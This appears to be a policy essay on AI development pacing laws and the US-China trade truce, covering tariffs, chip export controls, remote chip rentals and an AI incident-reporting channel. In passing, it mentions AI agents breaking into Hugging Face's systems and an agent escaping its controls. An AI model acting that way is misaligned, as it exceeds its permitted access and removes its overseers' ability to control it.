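Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express cites economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued half a century ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

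How well this applies depends on the rule. An audit costs about the same for a company of any size, so one that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue and 10 percent from a company with $200 million. A waiting period has the opposite effect, because the company whose newest model is most useful in research loses the most and a newcomer without a frontier model loses nothing. Anthropic would therefore lose more than almost any other company from the 60 to 90 day wait it proposed.

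Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Most start-ups would be exempt until they came close to competing with the leaders, which is also when the leaders would most like to stop them. But he wants the states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the regulations. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

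The main reply to the critics is that only a law can bind every firm. Suppose five developers promise to slow down, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping its promise for a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is only 33 percent. Their decisions would probably not be independent, since one company's defection would tempt the rest. A law would not guarantee compliance, but it would apply to companies that had promised nothing, and a regulator could block a training run, while a competitor could only object to it. Anthropic had been making this case since June, when Amodei called for faster political action in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and the company released a legislative proposal on testing.

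Other critics think the proposed law is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build it first and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but the company would again judge for itself whether that condition had been met.

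Even a law that bound every developer would need inspectors. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. A speed limit on self-improvement would therefore depend on the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. He explains that such access is expensive and awkward because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same reluctance among governments that feared what an inspector might learn. A law on pacing would have to specify how much of a company's secret information inspectors may see.

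## What the US-China truce and AI talks show

A pacing law in the United States would not bind developers in China, so slowing AI development in both countries would require the two governments to agree while still competing over AI. They have one partial agreement, the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. It suspended tariffs and export controls without deciding who may buy the best AI chips. Although the truce does not limit AI development, it is recent evidence of how the two governments treat a bargain that leaves the main dispute open.

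### What each side put on hold

In 2025 some US duties on Chinese goods reached 145 percent, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). China raised its own tariffs and began controlling exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and many other machines. China refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited by The National. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China announced much wider rare-earth controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that both sides shelved these two measures under the truce.

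| | Suspended under the truce | Left in force |
|---|---|---|
| China | Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Licensing of seven rare earths since April 2025 |
| China | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | General licensing, and a ban on sales to US military users |
| China | A 24 percent tariff on US goods | A 10 percent tariff |
| United States | Export limits on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | The blacklist itself |
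| United States | Tariffs above about 20 percent | Tariffs of about 20 percent |

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 to retaliate against American chip controls. It suspended the ban after Busan, but the chip controls stayed in place.

None of these measures has been permanently removed. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has suspended some restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its system of export controls. Either government could restore what it suspended much faster than it could build a battleship or train a new AI model.

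### Complaints and a two-month extension

China also promised to buy American soybeans and restore the flow of critical minerals. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead US trade negotiator, said China was meeting its target of 25 million tons of soybeans but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also said rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

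The complaint about minerals is harder to settle because a slow export licence may reflect either policy or ordinary bureaucracy, whereas anyone with customs data can check whether China has bought 25 million tons of soybeans. In November Bessent urged the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately". A former senior US official told The National that some people in the government think China "overpromised and underdelivered".

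Chinese officials mostly complain about US actions outside the truce's terms. In November, they objected to US sanctions on two Chinese companies over alleged links to Cuban oil shipping. They also want lower US tariffs on Chinese consumer goods before they commit to buying more American farm products, according to Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that on 23 September Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027, while the two sides explored "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". China issued the formal notices one day before the deadline. It separately extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, acting three days before that suspension would have lapsed.

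A two-month extension is easy to agree on because neither side gives up much, as Fearon's theory predicts. Even modest additions have been harder. In September the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. In late November a Chinese spokesman was still asking the United States to speed up its internal procedures so the cuts could take effect, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

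After the US Supreme Court struck down earlier tariffs, the administration began to replace them under a different law. In July it announced a 12.5 percent duty on Chinese goods over forced labour. Xu (2026) reports in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* that China condemned the duty but held off on retaliating. On 25 November the administration proposed a 20 percent tariff over excess manufacturing capacity and warned that the rate could rise to 40 percent if trade talks broke down.

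One trade analyst reads the 20 percent as a cap on both duties together. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* cites an estimate that the proposal would bring the average tariff on Chinese goods back to about 31 percent, near its level before the ruling. Greer, the US trade representative, said this was within the two sides' understanding. The truce survived a court decision that removed part of its legal basis, and the reason seems to be that China cares more about the level of the tariffs than the law behind them.

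The quarrel continued into the weeks before the next Trump-Xi meeting, planned for 14 and 15 December in Miami. Three US departments and agencies warned companies that they might lose assets in China under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed American sanctions or export controls. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The truce remained in force and was due to end on 10 January.

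### The trade the truce left out

The truce covers advanced chips no more than the truce of 1609 covered the Indies. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, partly to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits.

Within weeks of Busan, American chipmakers were lobbying for permission to sell more. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doubted whether China would accept the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Trump then allowed H200 sales under licence. From December 2025 through May 2026, his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, though not all of them were necessarily delivered, according to licensing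 data described in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

Chinese companies also rented the American chips they could not buy, using them remotely in foreign data centres, which was often legal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that such rentals would provide about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. This is large-scale displacement in response to a restriction that one rival imposed on the other.

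On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department acted against these rentals. Sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now require a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. So do sales to data centres anywhere outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Five days later the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, along with six related entities, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports.

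*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Yet a week later China kept its minerals ban suspended. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says this was partly because Chinese officials saw that divisions inside the US administration were driving the new controls, which gave them reason to protect their relationship with the president. Bessent's own department helped draft the rule, although the Commerce Department's export-control office normally writes such rules itself. A think-tank fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen one that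 the office had not written.

The rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, a US measure of processing performance, for certain kinds of data-centre access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which in about two weeks could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Export controls and a pause would therefore require much of the same information. The American official Jacob Helberg says in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question", because governments also need to know who can use it from abroad.

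But only the American side has this information. American suppliers and their customers now have to look into who owns the Chinese companies that rent their chips, while China has no comparable information about data centres in the United States. The controls could also make a later pause harder to inspect. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to use Chinese chips at home, where American officials would see much less of what it does.

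Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep Chinese developers a fixed distance behind while both countries went on improving their AI. A mutual pause would halt progress in both countries, so it might appeal to China, unless China suspected that the United States would keep its chip controls and use the pause to preserve its lead.

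### Access to American models

The two countries also dispute Chinese developers' use of American models. US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling these models, or training their own models on the outputs, and China's government rejected such allegations in July, Xu reports. Some American developers have also restricted access to their models. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, even those based outside China.

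Other countries could also find access less certain. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But the chip rule from the same week exempts American companies that build them there. A government asked to support an AI pause in return for access to American models would want to know which policy would last.

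### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The first US-China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no concrete agreement. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Chinese side used the talks to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry.

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI again, this time during their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still uses "AI".

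Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. The dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

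If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would need to know whether the United States had attacked them, and the channel would let them ask. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and they would probably need technical staff to handle them. He thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful report might have to explain how an agent escaped its controls, which could also reveal how capable the agent was.

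It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but press accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese account, as Rediff summarises it, mentions human control of AI in general but not this military commitment. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", without saying what they would cover or when officials would negotiate them.

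Neither government has agreed to slow down AI development. Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", which concerns who controls a model, not how fast its developer builds the next one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

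### Would the AI talks survive a new trade war?

Some features of the AI talks suggest they could. Nobody has to give up chips, customers or training runs to report a runaway agent. The Geneva talks took place on the day the United States announced it would quadruple its tariff on Chinese electric cars. China knew this was coming and sent its delegation anyway. An analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) took this as a sign that China had its own worries about AI. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on the day the new chip rule took effect.

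On the other hand, governments can easily cancel talks that require little of them. On 17 July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, the previous November. Limiting mineral exports would have hurt Chinese sellers as well as American buyers, but China gave up little by suspending the talks, because it was enlarging its nuclear arsenal and did not want to discuss limits on it. The Americans had been pressing it to explain its plans.

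The nuclear talks touched on something the two countries compete over, so they might have been more vulnerable than talks about AI accidents. But China has also suspended talks on subjects where the two do not compete. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. Climate talks resumed within about three months, while most of the military contacts took more than a year to resume. A shared interest did not prevent the suspension of the climate talks, but it may have helped them restart sooner.

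Taiwan was the cause of both suspensions, in 2022 and 2024. China has more often answered trade disputes with trade measures, such as the rare-earth controls of October 2025. Two suspensions and one meeting in Geneva are very little evidence, but they suggest that a large arms sale to Taiwan could threaten the AI dialogue more than a tariff would. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China warned the United States to handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious turbulence in relations, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

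A trade war could still interrupt the AI talks, even if neither side suspended them to punish the other. Bessent speaks for the United States on both subjects, and officials discussed AI in September at a trade meeting. If such meetings stopped, the AI talks would need new hosts, dates and perhaps negotiators. Giving the AI talks their own staff and calendar would reduce this risk, but the leaders might then give them less attention.

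The incident channel may last longer than the dialogue because it has no scheduled meetings to cancel, but it could also remain in place without working. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. If technical staff exchanged minor reports every month, they would at least learn quickly if the other side stopped answering.

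Countries can suspend one set of talks and still reach agreement elsewhere. In November 2024, four months after China stopped the nuclear talks, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either country to count warheads or admit inspectors, so it is weak evidence of whether a limit on AI training would survive a crisis.

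### What a year of truce can show

A single year is little evidence of how long the trade truce will last. Suppose half of all such truces are sturdy, with a 10 percent risk of collapse each year, and half are fragile, with a 50 percent risk. Of 100 truces, 45 sturdy and 25 fragile ones would survive the first year, so a truce that had lasted a year would have a 64 percent chance of being sturdy, up from 50 percent at the start. After five years the chance would be about 95 percent.

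The events the truce survived are more informative than the year it lasted. They included the Supreme Court's ruling, two rounds of replacement tariffs, the November chip rule and complaints that each side was breaking its word. Neither government treated every grievance as a reason to restore all the measures it had suspended, so the truce was less fragile than the fleets' agreement, which a single night's cheating would have ended.

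Both governments also knew that ending the truce would hurt them. They had seen in 2025 how quickly one restriction led to another, and Chinese mineral controls had helped make the United States back down. If either side raises tariffs, the other will know at once and can respond within days, so breaking the truce first brings little lasting advantage. A secret training run during an AI pause, however, could stay hidden until it was too late to respond. The year of truce is therefore some evidence that these governments can keep a visible and quickly reversible bargain while they quarrel over chips. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep one that depends on detecting hidden work.

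Their ability to hurt each other may not last either. The United States is urging other countries to find mineral suppliers outside China, and Chinese companies are developing their own advanced chips. Each side is using the truce to become less dependent on the other, and whichever succeeds first will have less to fear from ending it.

The truce also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. Xi has reason to want calm before a Communist Party congress in October 2027. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take their seats in January, a week before the truce expires. A bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China is already before Congress. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China would probably treat such limits as a red line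 and retaliate.
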